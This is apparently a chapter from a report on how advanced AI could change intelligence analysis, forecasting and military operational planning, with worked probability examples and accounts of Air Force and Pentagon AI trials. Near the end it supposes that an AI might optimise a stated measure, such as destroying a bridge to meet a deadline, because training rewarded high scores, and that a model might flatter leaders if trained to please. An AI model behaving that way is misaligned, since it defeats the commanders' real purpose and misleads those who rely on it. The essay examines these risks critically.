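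The named officer might still approve whatever the machine proposed, especially while supervising dozens of conversations. SCSP would add a second officer to look for signs of a hostile service, with good reason. A rival could fill message boards with invented colonels, each run by AI, and have them exchange messages with the recruiting service's AI. The recruiting service would then see a growing number of friendly conversations but hardly anyone willing to meet, and some of those who did come might be there to identify the officer. Analysts, who weigh sources' reports against other evidence, might notice the problem first if several new sources made the same mistake about a tank brigade.

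## Writing intelligence assessments and warning of attack

When a colonel tells a foreign intelligence service that a military exercise is cover for an invasion, an analyst checks the claim against satellite images, intercepted calls and public statements, then writes an assessment of how likely an attack is. Services have long described this work as part of the intelligence cycle. They collect information, process it into a usable form, analyse it and deliver the results to decision-makers, whose reactions guide the next round of collection.

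AGI could do an analyst's thinking from beginning to end, but its conclusions would still depend on what the service had collected.

### From the question to the briefing

A minister might ask whether the exercise is dangerous. The analyst turns this into a question that evidence could settle, such as whether the rival's ground forces will cross the border before 1 June. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that AI was poor at writing such questions in the company's trials. It assumed that data existed when it did not, wrote ambiguous criteria and missed the political context. Good Judgment sells forecasts by people, so it has an interest in finding such weaknesses. AGI would not have them, but it would need to know what the minister was deciding. If the choice is whether to cancel soldiers' leave, the useful date for the question is the last day on which cancelling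 it would help.

The analyst then sorts through what may be thousands of reports that mention the exercise. The CIA has tried AI on translation and data processing, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. AGI could read every report in its original language, including those nobody had time to open. The agency would first have to standardise its files, and John Ratcliffe announced an "aggressive data sprint" to do this in a speech published as the CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026).

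A system that reads everything also creates a security problem, because agencies divide secrets among their staff so that one traitor cannot reveal them all. An analyst who is not cleared to see the colonel's reports might notice that the system's estimate of the probability of an invasion had suddenly risen, and guess that the agency had a source on the planning staff. The agency could run separate copies of the system on separate sets of files, but each copy would miss some connections between files.

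Analysts have to judge the source and the information separately, since an honest colonel can repeat a false rumour. They also have to check whether two reports have the same origin. If two allied services both pay the colonel and use different code names for him, one claim may look like two independent ones. AGI could notice that the reports share odd details, but to confirm that they came from the same person, each service might have to tell the other who its source was.

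The analyst now compares three hypotheses: the rival is training, bluffing to win concessions or preparing to invade. Fuel deliveries are consistent with all three, so they are weak evidence for any one. Sending fresh blood to field hospitals is much more likely before an invasion than during training or a bluff. Current models can list hypotheses in seconds, but some of those hypotheses will be convincing and wrong. A fluent explanation can also make analysts feel that they understand the rival when they have only read a well-organised guess. A supervisor could test an analyst's understanding by taking the draft away and asking which new report would change the analyst's mind.

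The analyst should still list some hypotheses before asking a model, or they may never consider one that it left out.

The assessment then states a judgement and the analyst's confidence in it. American intelligence rules define "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80% and treat confidence separately. An analyst might judge an invasion likely but have low confidence because the judgement relies mainly on the colonel. A model can easily produce both statements, but its estimate of 70% is meaningful only if about 70% of the events to which it gives that figure happen.

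Managers and other analysts review the draft before it goes out. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) suggests that AI could make review more efficient because it involves so much human redundancy. Some of that redundancy is useful because a second reader may catch what the first one missed. This is less likely if the same model writes and checks the draft. Junior analysts also learn by arguing with reviewers, so an agency that automates both drafting and review may later lack people who can tell when the model is wrong.

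Finally, a briefer presents the assessment and answers questions. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes letting readers question the latest analysis through a chat system. AGI could answer questions at any hour and explain every source it was allowed to mention. But a minister could keep rephrasing a question until the answer suited them. Reviewers could detect this from a log of the questions if they were allowed to read it.

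### The CIA's plans and its first AI report

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, described the agency's plans in a speech on 9 April 2026. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. AI "coworkers" will help analysts draft key judgements, edit their prose, check drafts against the agency's standards and spot trends. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that Ellis expects these coworkers to be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

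Ellis said that the assistants "won't do the thinking for our analysts". This is hard to reconcile with the plan for them to help draft key judgements, which are an assessment's main conclusions. If a draft calls an invasion unlikely, an analyst has to argue against it to reach a different conclusion. In June, Ratcliffe set a different limit, saying that "only people can decide which path to follow", which would allow a machine to do most of the analysis.

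Press accounts of the first AI report differ. Defense One reports only that the CIA used AI to generate it, while Semafor adds that no human was involved and The Decoder, citing Politico, calls it fully autonomous. None of them names the subject, the model or the sources, or says whether anyone reviewed the report before it went out. The type of report is also unclear, because agencies use the word both for a single piece of collected information and for an analytical paper. Summarizing a foreign broadcast would be routine for AI in 2026, but assessing whether a rival was about to invade would be a much bigger step.

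The CIA's plans still mark a rapid change. In late 2023 and early 2024, when the Special Competitive Studies Project and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute held workshops on AI and analysis, managers in the American and Australian services were banning generative AI or limiting it to narrow jobs such as summarising documents. The project forecast that models available within three years would solve complex problems and deliver well-reasoned assessments at scale. Models now solve complex problems, but it is harder to check whether they deliver such assessments at scale, because the assessments are secret.

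### Proposals to replace the intelligence cycle

Some intelligence professionals think AI should change the procedure itself. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) proposes that collection, analysis and delivery should happen at the same time. Grunspan is a retired CIA officer, and the other two work on digital strategy at the agency. If the colonel warned of an invasion, a joint team of people and AI systems could redirect a satellite, revise the assessment and alert the minister without passing the matter between departments.

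The proposal describes three expected phases of change. AI first automates repetitive work while officers check its output, and then helps them develop hypotheses. In the last phase, it monitors world events, develops strategies and "autonomously detects and exploits opportunities to influence adversarial behavior", while people concentrate on oversight, ethics and final decisions. The proposal does not explain how people would make the final decisions if the system exploits opportunities autonomously.

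In the second phase, Grunspan and colleagues want AI to "synthesize new data to fill gaps", which is worrying because a gap in intelligence can itself be a finding. If the service has heard nothing from a tank brigade for a week, the minister needs to know that, and a plausible estimate of the brigade's position could hide it. The system would have to label every invented value, and each later summary would have to include the label.

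The last phase would also change what intelligence is for. Russo (2026), in *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?*, objects that shaping an adversary's behaviour blurs the line between analysis and advocacy. Shaping behaviour would also make accuracy harder to measure. Suppose a team predicts that a rival will call off its invasion and also runs an operation to divide the rival's generals. If the invasion does not happen, the team can take credit for both, and if warning signs persist, it has a reason to play them down.

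The Cipher Brief's article, by practitioners building a new intelligence team, makes a narrower and more convincing proposal. It would replace the finished paper with a searchable record of the reasoning, including the hypotheses analysts considered and the weight they gave each source. The record would keep every judgement as the analyst first made it. If an analyst gave the invasion a 10% chance and it then happened, a reviewer could trace the mistake to, say, too little trust in the colonel.

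The practitioners add that this would measure accuracy without necessarily improving it. They go too far in suggesting that such measurement is possible for the first time, since David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored about 1,500 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports in a 2014 study, but AI would make it much less work.

One argument for leaving judgement to human analysts is that a model's explanation may not faithfully describe how it reached its conclusion. This is a real problem, but people also make up reasons after reaching a conclusion. An agency could test both by removing the evidence that supposedly decided the matter and seeing whether the conclusion changed. A model is easier to test because it can start again without remembering its first answer.

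*AI and Expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as delegation. Decision-makers cannot watch a rival's missiles or attend its cabinet meetings, so they entrust an intelligence service with observing the world and making sense of it. A service that uses an AI system delegates part of that job to the system. A minister can still hold the head of the service responsible for a bad warning, but the head may be unable to explain why the system gave it.

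### How well AI forecasts world events

Whether to delegate a judgement to a machine depends partly on how well the machine makes it. The best evidence comes from public forecasting contests, although the main ones mix geopolitics with economics, technology and other subjects. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose past predictions have been exceptionally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the benchmark's two kinds of questions. Dataset questions come from databases, including one on armed conflict. Market questions come from forecasting platforms and often concern one-off events.

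ForecastBench bases its scores on the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an invasion an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The benchmark adjusts for how hard the questions are, then converts the average *B* into an index equal to 100 × (1 − √*B*), where 50 matches uninformed guessing and 100 is perfect.

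According to Good Judgment, superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions in April 2026 and the best AI scored 75.8 (Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059). By July, a system from the company Cassi AI had moved slightly ahead of the superforecasters' median on those questions. On the overall leaderboard, the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind (*p* = 0.41 for Cassi).

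The comparison has two weaknesses. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the institute has to extrapolate from those results. Systems can also copy the market's estimate. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found none that reliably beat the market price on market questions. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A strong score may therefore show little more than that a system can recognise a good crowd estimate.

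Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a cleaner test in which AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same questions at the same time, and the AI systems cannot see the professionals' answers. For a yes-or-no question, the AI team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. If the professionals gave 80% to an event that occurred, a score of −20 means that the AI team gave it about 65%. The table shows the AI team's average score in each round, as reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

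| Round | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). Each team combined ten forecasters. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system, down from nine in the spring. Adding more AI systems to the team did not help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

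An AI also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). A year earlier, the forecaster Robert de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now considers them close, though he works with an AI forecasting company.

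In this one skill, AI is already near the level that AGI would require. It seems to be weaker on conditional questions, such as whether the rival would invade if the minister cancelled a summit. Ministers ask such questions constantly, because they want to know what their own choices would change. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at these questions about a year earlier. Experts there still think it trails the best superforecasters.

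### Why secret questions are different

Forecasters predicting an election can use polls, news reports and often a prediction market price. If only a dozen people know about a rival's invasion plan, forecasters have no informed crowd to copy. The rival will also try to mislead them, which a carmaker seldom does to people predicting its sales.

Public contests also use questions that can be clearly answered within months, but an intelligence service may never learn whether a rival's president seriously considered attacking and then backed down.

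Forecasting habits that work well on ordinary questions can be dangerous when warning of an attack. Metaculus advised its own AI forecasters that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This advice is usually sound, but an attack is a break from the status quo.

Secret information can make some questions easier to forecast. For example, an intelligence service that had read an invasion order would forecast the invasion better than any public prediction market. The fairest test would be to give AI and human analysts the same classified files, have both record probabilities before the outcomes are known, and score them over several years. Old cases are less useful because the AI's training data may include the outcomes.

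### A warning that is usually wrong

If one in 100 of a rival's military exercises is cover for an attack, 10,000 exercises would include 100 attacks. A warning system that raises the alarm before 90% of attacks, but also before 5% of harmless exercises, would catch 90 of the attacks and raise 495 false alarms among the other 9,900 exercises. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, would be correct.

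Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would leave 99 false alarms, so 90 of 189 alarms, or about 48%, would be right. By contrast, a system that caught every attack but kept the 5% false alarm rate would be right in only about 17% of its alarms. The reason is easiest to see in terms of odds:

odds of attack after an alarm = odds before × (share of attacks caught ÷ false alarm rate)

If the chance of an attack is 1%, the odds are 1 to 99. Suspicious activity that appears 90% of the time when an attack is coming and 5% of the time when one isn't multiplies those odds by 18 (90% divided by 5%), which raises the chance of an attack to about 15%. If the false alarm rate fell from 5% to 1%, the same activity would multiply the odds by 90 and raise the chance to about 48%. AGI would therefore help most by finding innocent explanations for suspicious activity, such as a fuel delivery that the rival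 makes every spring.

The result also depends on other evidence. If the colonel's report had already raised the chance of an attack to 20%, an alarm from the original system would raise it to about 82%. If a second system had the same error rates but its mistakes were independent of the first system's, an alarm from both would be right about 77% of the time. If both used the same model and the same intercepted calls, the second alarm might add no information.

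An alarm that is usually false can still be worth acting on. If mobilising costs 10 units and would prevent 100 units of losses in an attack, a 15% chance of attack justifies it, because the expected saving is 15 units. But a minister might stop listening after five false alarms. With 20 exercises a year, the original system would raise about one false alarm a year, and the improved system about one every five years. When there is no alarm, the chance of an attack falls from 1% to about 0.1%, which is reassuring but does not rule one out.

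Ordinary accuracy scores can hide the difference between a useful warning system and a useless one. A forecaster who gave every exercise a 1% chance of being an attack would have an average Brier score of 0.0099 and would never warn anyone. The original system, which catches 90% of attacks, would score 0.0086 if it stated the correct probability after each alarm or silence. An agency that looked only at the average could easily miss this improvement.

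The error rates would be uncertain because attacks are rare. If a system detected nine out of ten past attacks, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 56% to nearly 100%. A minister who heard that it was "90% accurate" should ask how many attacks it had been tested on and how many false alarms it had raised.

### What better analysis cannot fix

If a rival's president has told one general in person to attack and left no other trace, AGI may be unable to tell whether a military exercise is preparation for that attack or harmless. But it could still help guide collection. For example, it could work out that one photograph of a particular railway yard would settle the question better than a thousand more intercepted calls, though someone would still have to get the photograph.

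The rival may also aim its deception at the machine. If it knows that the system watches fuel deliveries, it can send extra fuel to every exercise until the system learns to ignore such deliveries. This kind of deception also works on people. Egypt held repeated exercises before it attacked Israel in October 1973, and Israel had partly mobilised that spring for an attack that did not come. AGI could draw on this history and give more weight to preparations that are hard to fake, such as calling up doctors. The rival could rehearse its deception on a similar system, so the service would have good reason to keep its model and list of warning signs secret. A sudden fall in alarms with no change in the rival's forces would be grounds to suspect deception.

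A president may send troops to a border before deciding whether to invade. An honest assessment might then put the chance of invasion at 60% if talks collapse and 10% if they continue. AGI could give better estimates than people do and update them every hour, but it could not remove the uncertainty. The warning might also change the president's decision. If the threatened country mobilises in response and the president then backs down, a correct warning will look like a false alarm.

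Leaders may ignore even a good warning. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable and that the decision-makers who receive intelligence make the worst mistakes more often than the people who produce it. Stalin had many warnings of the German invasion in 1941 and dismissed them. Leaders have their own beliefs and political interests, and the evidence can usually support more than one view.

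AGI could help by answering a leader's objections patiently and by showing how often its earlier warnings had been right. With no career to protect, it might deliver bad news more bluntly than an official would, unless its developers had trained it to please. It could also argue the opposite case every time, but Betts doubted that a permanent devil's advocate would work, because leaders would come to treat the objections as a ritual. They could do the same with a machine. Leaders may also have good reason to disbelieve a system that has been wrong five times out of six.

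Betts's most fatalistic conclusion was that governments need a "tolerance for disaster". For a state facing the rival's exercise, that could mean keeping enough troops and ammunition near the border to survive the first days of an attack that nobody predicted.

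## Planning military operations

If the rival's army does cross the border, the threatened state has to counter-attack with the troops and ammunition it kept there. Suppose the invaders seize a bridge on the only road to a large town. The defenders' high command orders a brigade, a force of a few thousand soldiers, to retake the bridge so that relief convoys can reach the town. The brigade's staff has two days to produce a plan.

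### From the commander's intent to the order

Everything in the plan should serve the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose, its key tasks and the situation it should produce. *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook from the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, explains how a staff turns that intent into an order. The table applies the handbook's steps to the bridge.

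| Step | What the brigade's staff does | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | Works out how much time there is and alerts the units | Calculation |
| Mission analysis | Establishes what the order requires, what stands in the way and what nobody knows yet | Partly calculation, partly settling the purpose |
| Course of action development | Finds several ways to take the bridge | Search |
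| Course of action analysis | War-games each option, move by move, against enemy responses | Search and calculation |
| Comparison | Scores the options against agreed criteria | Calculation, once someone has chosen the criteria |
| Approval | Recommends an option, which the commander accepts, changes or rejects | Settling the purpose and the acceptable risk |
| Order | Writes down who does what, where and when | Drafting |

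Mission analysis alone has 18 parts in the handbook. One is to separate specified tasks, which the order states, from implied tasks, which the staff must infer. For example, an order to retake a bridge may not mention that the bridge must still be able to carry a loaded lorry, or that someone must clear the mines from the road. The staff also chooses its criteria for comparing options at this stage, before it has any options, which makes it harder to pick criteria that suit a favourite plan.

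The Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web* says a course of action must be suitable for the task, feasible with the time, space and resources available, complete, different from the other options, and acceptable, meaning that the expected gains justify the expected losses. Software can check some aspects of feasibility, such as whether a brigade has enough lorries. Acceptability also depends on political priorities. For example, whether taking a bridge is worth 200 casualties depends on how much the town it leads to matters, and the commander has to get that judgment from the political leadership.

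According to the handbook *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023), units short of time often skip planning steps, and early mistakes cause more trouble as planning continues. It also reports that staffs do better in exercises when they have practised the procedure beforehand. Even a system no better than a competent staff officer would be useful, because it could complete every step quickly.

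### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI's ability to find courses of action in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. The problems are small and urgent, such as choosing aircraft and weapons to strike a set of targets.

During DASH-2 in August 2025, human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates a 400-fold difference in speed from these figures, since the staff took about 320 seconds per course of action and the AI tools took about 0.8 seconds.

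A commander waiting for a set of options would see a gain of less than 400-fold. The machines took eight seconds and the staff took 16 minutes, so the machines were 120 times as fast. The rest of the 400-fold gain comes from the machines' seven extra plans, which are useful only if they would work. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the machines' plans would not, because of subtle errors such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. If an officer needed two minutes to check each of the ten plans, checking them would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three.

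The official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025), differs. It reports that the machines generated 30 times more options than people working alone and were about as accurate. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about one every 0.6 seconds, close to Claude's rate, so the factor of 30 probably measures something else, perhaps the output of people using the tools. The task was also narrower than "battle plans" suggests, because the tools matched weapons to targets that someone had already identified.

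DASH-3 followed in September 2025. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that human staff took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97% for the best AI tool. Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work, said that the AI systems took less than a minute and were "up to 90% faster". These figures do not quite match, because cutting 19 minutes by 90% leaves 1.9 minutes, and getting below one minute requires a cut of about 95%.

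The 97% is the score of the best tool from seven teams, while the 48% describes people in general. Suppose seven tools were equally good, each with an 80% chance of producing a valid plan, and each submitted 20 plans. Luck alone would raise the best score to about 91% on average. If seven human crews each had a 48% chance, the best crew's score would average about 63%. Luck can't explain the whole gap between 48% and 97%, but a headquarters that bought the winning tool should expect it to do somewhat worse next time.

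Ohlund gave further reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately put participants under stress and gave them problems outside their usual training. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same briefing material, about 20 pages long, but the winning company had reorganised all of it so its software could read it. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of the process.

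An experienced staff working on a familiar problem would probably do better than 48%, but wars produce many unfamiliar problems. People also often forgot what they had read, while the best tools retained everything, an advantage they would keep in a real headquarters.

In May 2026, the Air Force linked tools for three steps in the MASH experiment. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain whose team could do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. This is far below 400 because people still had to read and choose. A week's practice may also explain some of the gain. Ohlund told DefenseScoop in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the data analysis was unfinished but early trends resembled the previous results.

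A later round had rules of engagement that changed during the scenario and problems with no perfect answer. These problems are closer to what a brigade faces at the bridge, but the percentage of valid answers is much harder to determine. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

### Automating the whole procedure

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, April 2026) proposes software for every planning step, using published American doctrine. Park is an officer at South Korea's defence ministry. In the paper's example, a battalion has to secure a hill and a road. A language model extracts the specified and implied tasks from higher headquarters' order, while other models combine maps, weather, images and reports of the enemy.

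The system then estimates where unseen enemy units are. It starts from the enemy's doctrine, which might put command posts on high ground and artillery behind hills, and fits that pattern to the terrain. It updates the units' positions as sightings arrive, and draws observed units with solid lines and estimated ones with dashed lines. Next, it generates courses of action, war-games them against the enemy's most likely plan and ranks them by probability of success, expected losses and reliability. The commander sees the reasons for the ranking and makes the decision.

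A system that follows doctrine step by step is easier to correct than a single model that turns an order straight into a plan. If the recommended plan is bad, the staff can find out whether the system misread the order, misplaced an enemy company or ran a poor war game. But an enemy who knows that the software predicts artillery behind hills can put it somewhere else. The war game also needs a position for every unit, so an estimated position may influence the result as much as a confirmed sighting.

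Planners who test plans only against the enemy's most likely response can choose the wrong plan. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the enemy will respond as expected. Plan A has an 80% chance of success against that response and a 10% chance against the alternative, while plan B has a 70% chance and a 60% chance. Plan A does better in a war game that tests only the expected response, but its overall chance of success is (0.7 × 80%) + (0.3 × 10%) = 59%, compared with 67% for plan B.

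Park and colleagues have not tested the system and leave validation by simulation to future work. Their claim that current AI can generate all possible courses of action goes too far, since changing the timing of one platoon creates a new course of action. They think a human commander should always make the final decision because lives depend on it.

The US Air Force wants its war games to have an AI agent for every entity on both sides. Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, reports that Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis, described the fog of war as "not something we really know how to incorporate". Niewood hopes that AI personas of commanders will help, but warns that adversaries may think differently from Americans. The risk of missing this difference is greater when the same model plays both sides, because the simulated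 enemy may then behave like an American officer.

### Maven and other tools in use

The best-known system in use is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a map that combines drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources. Image-recognition software marks possible targets. A user can pick one, compare weapons by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. Palantir also lists deliberate planning among Maven's functions. A former technical chief of the programme said language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

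The public evidence is mostly about targeting, which is only part of planning. CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. This compares exercises with a war.

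The Pentagon is extending Maven to more routine parts of planning by adding data on logistics, supply chains, budgets and unit readiness, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said the war with Iran had shown the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions inventory.

Maven has relied on Anthropic's Claude for its language functions. DefenseScoop reported that, after a dispute over the terms of use, the Pentagon prepared to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October 2026. The model behind a staff's planning tool may therefore change for contractual reasons, and the staff should test the new model before relying on it in the same ways as the old one.

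### What AGI would add

Logistics would probably improve first because the arithmetic is clear. Suppose the attack on the bridge needs 600 tonnes of fuel and ammunition a day, and the brigade has 50 lorries that carry ten tonnes each. If a round trip takes 24 hours, they deliver 500 tonnes a day and the attack stalls. An AGI might rearrange loading times and routes to cut the trip to 18 hours, which raises deliveries to about 667 tonnes a day. If the enemy then destroys 20 lorries, the other 30 can deliver only 400 tonnes a day, and the trip would have to be cut to 12 hours to supply the attack.

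Faster planning can make shortages worse. A force with 20,000 suitable weapons that uses two on each target can strike 1,000 targets a day for only ten days. An AGI would predict this shortage and might recommend fewer strikes, but it could not get more missiles from a factory by the next week. Training also takes time. If a brigade has never crossed a river at night, an AGI can design the rehearsals, but the soldiers still have to carry them out.

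Campaign design means arranging several operations so that each makes the next possible. A brigade might have to take a bridge, and another force reopen a railway, before the army could push the invaders back to the border. An AGI could compare thousands of such sequences and list the assumptions behind each. It could not decide whether the war's aim is to restore the border or to destroy the invading army, because that choice belongs to the political leadership.

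Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, doubt that AI can handle the unprecedented problems that commanders face. In a July 2025 exercise at the US Army War College about a Chinese cyber-attack, neither the students nor their AI system considered Taiwan, which the exercise papers did not mention. They conclude that generative AI cannot reason about the unknown. But the students missed Taiwan too, and the system ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the exercise shows a failure of one system and one group. By definition, an AGI could think of Taiwan when a good strategist would.

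AGI would also help when a plan begins to fail. The Army handbook advises commanders to reframe the problem, going back to what they are trying to achieve, if the desired conditions have changed or the current approach cannot produce them. Busy staffs may notice this late. An AGI could monitor all of a plan's assumptions at once and have another plan ready if, for example, the river rose. *Beyond Linear Planning* (Liikola and Blomvall, 2025) argues that teams of AI agents could change operational planning more deeply, so that it no longer follows a linear sequence. However, a battalion that needs three hours to turn round cannot follow a new plan every ten minutes. Past some point, it is better to keep a slightly worse plan that everyone has understood than to keep improving it.

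### An enemy who adapts

The enemy will try to predict the plan. Suppose the brigade can cross the river north or south of the bridge, and the enemy can defend only one crossing strongly. The table gives the brigade's chance of success.

| Brigade's crossing | Enemy defends north | Enemy defends south |
|---|---|---|
| North | 30% | 80% |
| South | 60% | 20% |

The northern crossing looks better on average, so a system that picks the best option will choose it. An enemy with similar software will expect this and defend the north, which cuts the chance of success to 30%. If the brigade instead chooses at random, with a four in nine chance of going north, it has about a 47% chance of success whichever crossing the enemy defends. No other probability of going north guarantees as high a chance of success. An AGI would work this out immediately, but a commander might find it hard to tell the families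 of dead soldiers that the crossing was chosen at random.

Deception can work better than randomness. If the brigade attacks in the north and has a 70% chance of persuading the enemy to defend the south, its chance of success is (0.7 × 80%) + (0.3 × 30%) = 65%. An AGI could write false radio traffic, time the movement of decoy lorries and check that nothing in the real preparations contradicted the story. But decoys need drivers and fuel, and the enemy may see through the trick and pretend to believe it. After a few operations, the enemy will also have examples of the system's deceptions to learn from.

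### Smaller staffs

Headquarters have grown because each new kind of warfare brings more information and more decisions. Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025) describes the result as too many people involved, in a structure that has changed little since Napoleon. Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, compare three designs for AI-enabled staffs and prefer one that can adapt. They conclude that small staffs produce better options faster than large ones. The Pentagon's AI office supported the work and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which sells such systems, so independent trials would be valuable.

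A small headquarters is harder to find and bomb, but Jensen and Strohmeyer still want people who can verify the system's recommendations and take over if the network fails. This requirement could limit staff cuts more than the daily workload does. If a brigade reduces its planning staff from 60 to 12 and works in two shifts, six people are on duty when jamming cuts off the AI. They would have to do by hand what 30 people did before, and they may not have practised it for months. A model running on the brigade's own computers would help during jamming, but a strike could destroy those computers.

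AGI could change who makes decisions as well as how many people work on them. Under mission command, the American army's command philosophy, a commander states the purpose and trusts subordinates to choose the method. Wilcox and Metcalf worry that automated staff work will undermine this trust, and argue that good commanders have an emotional understanding of their troops that machines cannot replicate. An AGI could recognise exhaustion as well as a good officer, but only if it could observe the soldiers or received honest reports about them. A company commander may admit to an old friend on the brigade staff that the company cannot attack again, but leave this out of a report that software will read.

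AGI could give a headquarters enough planning capacity for a general to direct individual platoons. An army could also give each battalion its own AGI, so that junior commanders could plan as well as a full staff does. The second arrangement would withstand jamming better, because a battalion that lost contact with headquarters could continue to plan.

### How plans would fail

A plan can be logically sound but rest on a false fact. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports that the strike was likely American and killed more than 100 schoolchildren. Just Security describes a target record from the Defense Intelligence Agency that still labelled the building as part of a military base, years after a fence had separated the two. Officers reportedly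 used the record without checking it against current images.

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped to identify the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. Five months after the strike, the Pentagon had released no findings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN sources who said that the targeting software had repeatedly warned officials to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency". An AGI could have compared the record with satellite images and the school's website in seconds, but if the sources are right, officials might have ignored its warning too.

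If a person spends ten minutes checking each target, 1,000 targets take about 167 hours, or more than eight hours for each member of a 20-person cell. A headquarters that strikes 1,000 targets a day with so few people has either automated the checks or dropped some of them. Warning signs would include target records older than the latest images and a growing share of alerts that staff dismiss without opening the file.

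A system may also take the goal too literally. If the order is to retake the bridge by Friday with the fewest casualties, the highest-scoring plan might be to shell the defenders until they leave, even if the shelling destroys the bridge. The brigade would hold the site by Friday, but the convoys that need the bridge could not cross. An AGI would understand that the bridge is for the convoys, but it might follow the stated measure anyway if its training had rewarded high scores. A plan that does very well on the listed criteria and poorly on everything else deserves suspicion. The staff can test for this by adding an obvious requirement, such as a usable road, and seeing whether the recommendation changes completely.

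Approval can become a formality even when everyone involved knows that the machine makes mistakes. In another Army War College war game in July 2025, a team asked the same AI system for a plan early on. The plan looked sound, and the players took 30 minutes to realise that it ignored limits on resources. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the delay nearly cost the team the game. They acknowledge that such evidence is anecdotal, but it is worrying because the players had already found the error and could understand it.

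Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the DASH site during the 2025 experiments, told SIGNAL Media that a human will always make the final decision, but that many decisions are available and they arrive faster and faster. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* quotes another official, Cropsey, who argues that people can check AI in narrow uses because they have a fairly good intuition for how the results should look. A commander may have that intuition about one airstrike but not about a six-month campaign with 4,000 linked tasks.

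A commander who has stopped weighing the options an AI system proposes will usually take the first one listed and struggle to explain what was wrong with the second. Staff can test for this by changing the order of the options. If the commander still picks whichever comes first, he or she has been accepting the system's ranking without judging the plans.

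## Advising leaders in a crisis

When war may be hours or days away, a head of government turns to a small group of advisers. They establish what has happened, judge what the opponent wants, set out the options and predict how the opponent would respond to each. AGI could do this thinking too, but it is harder to say whether its advice would make war less likely.

### The advisers' job in October 1962

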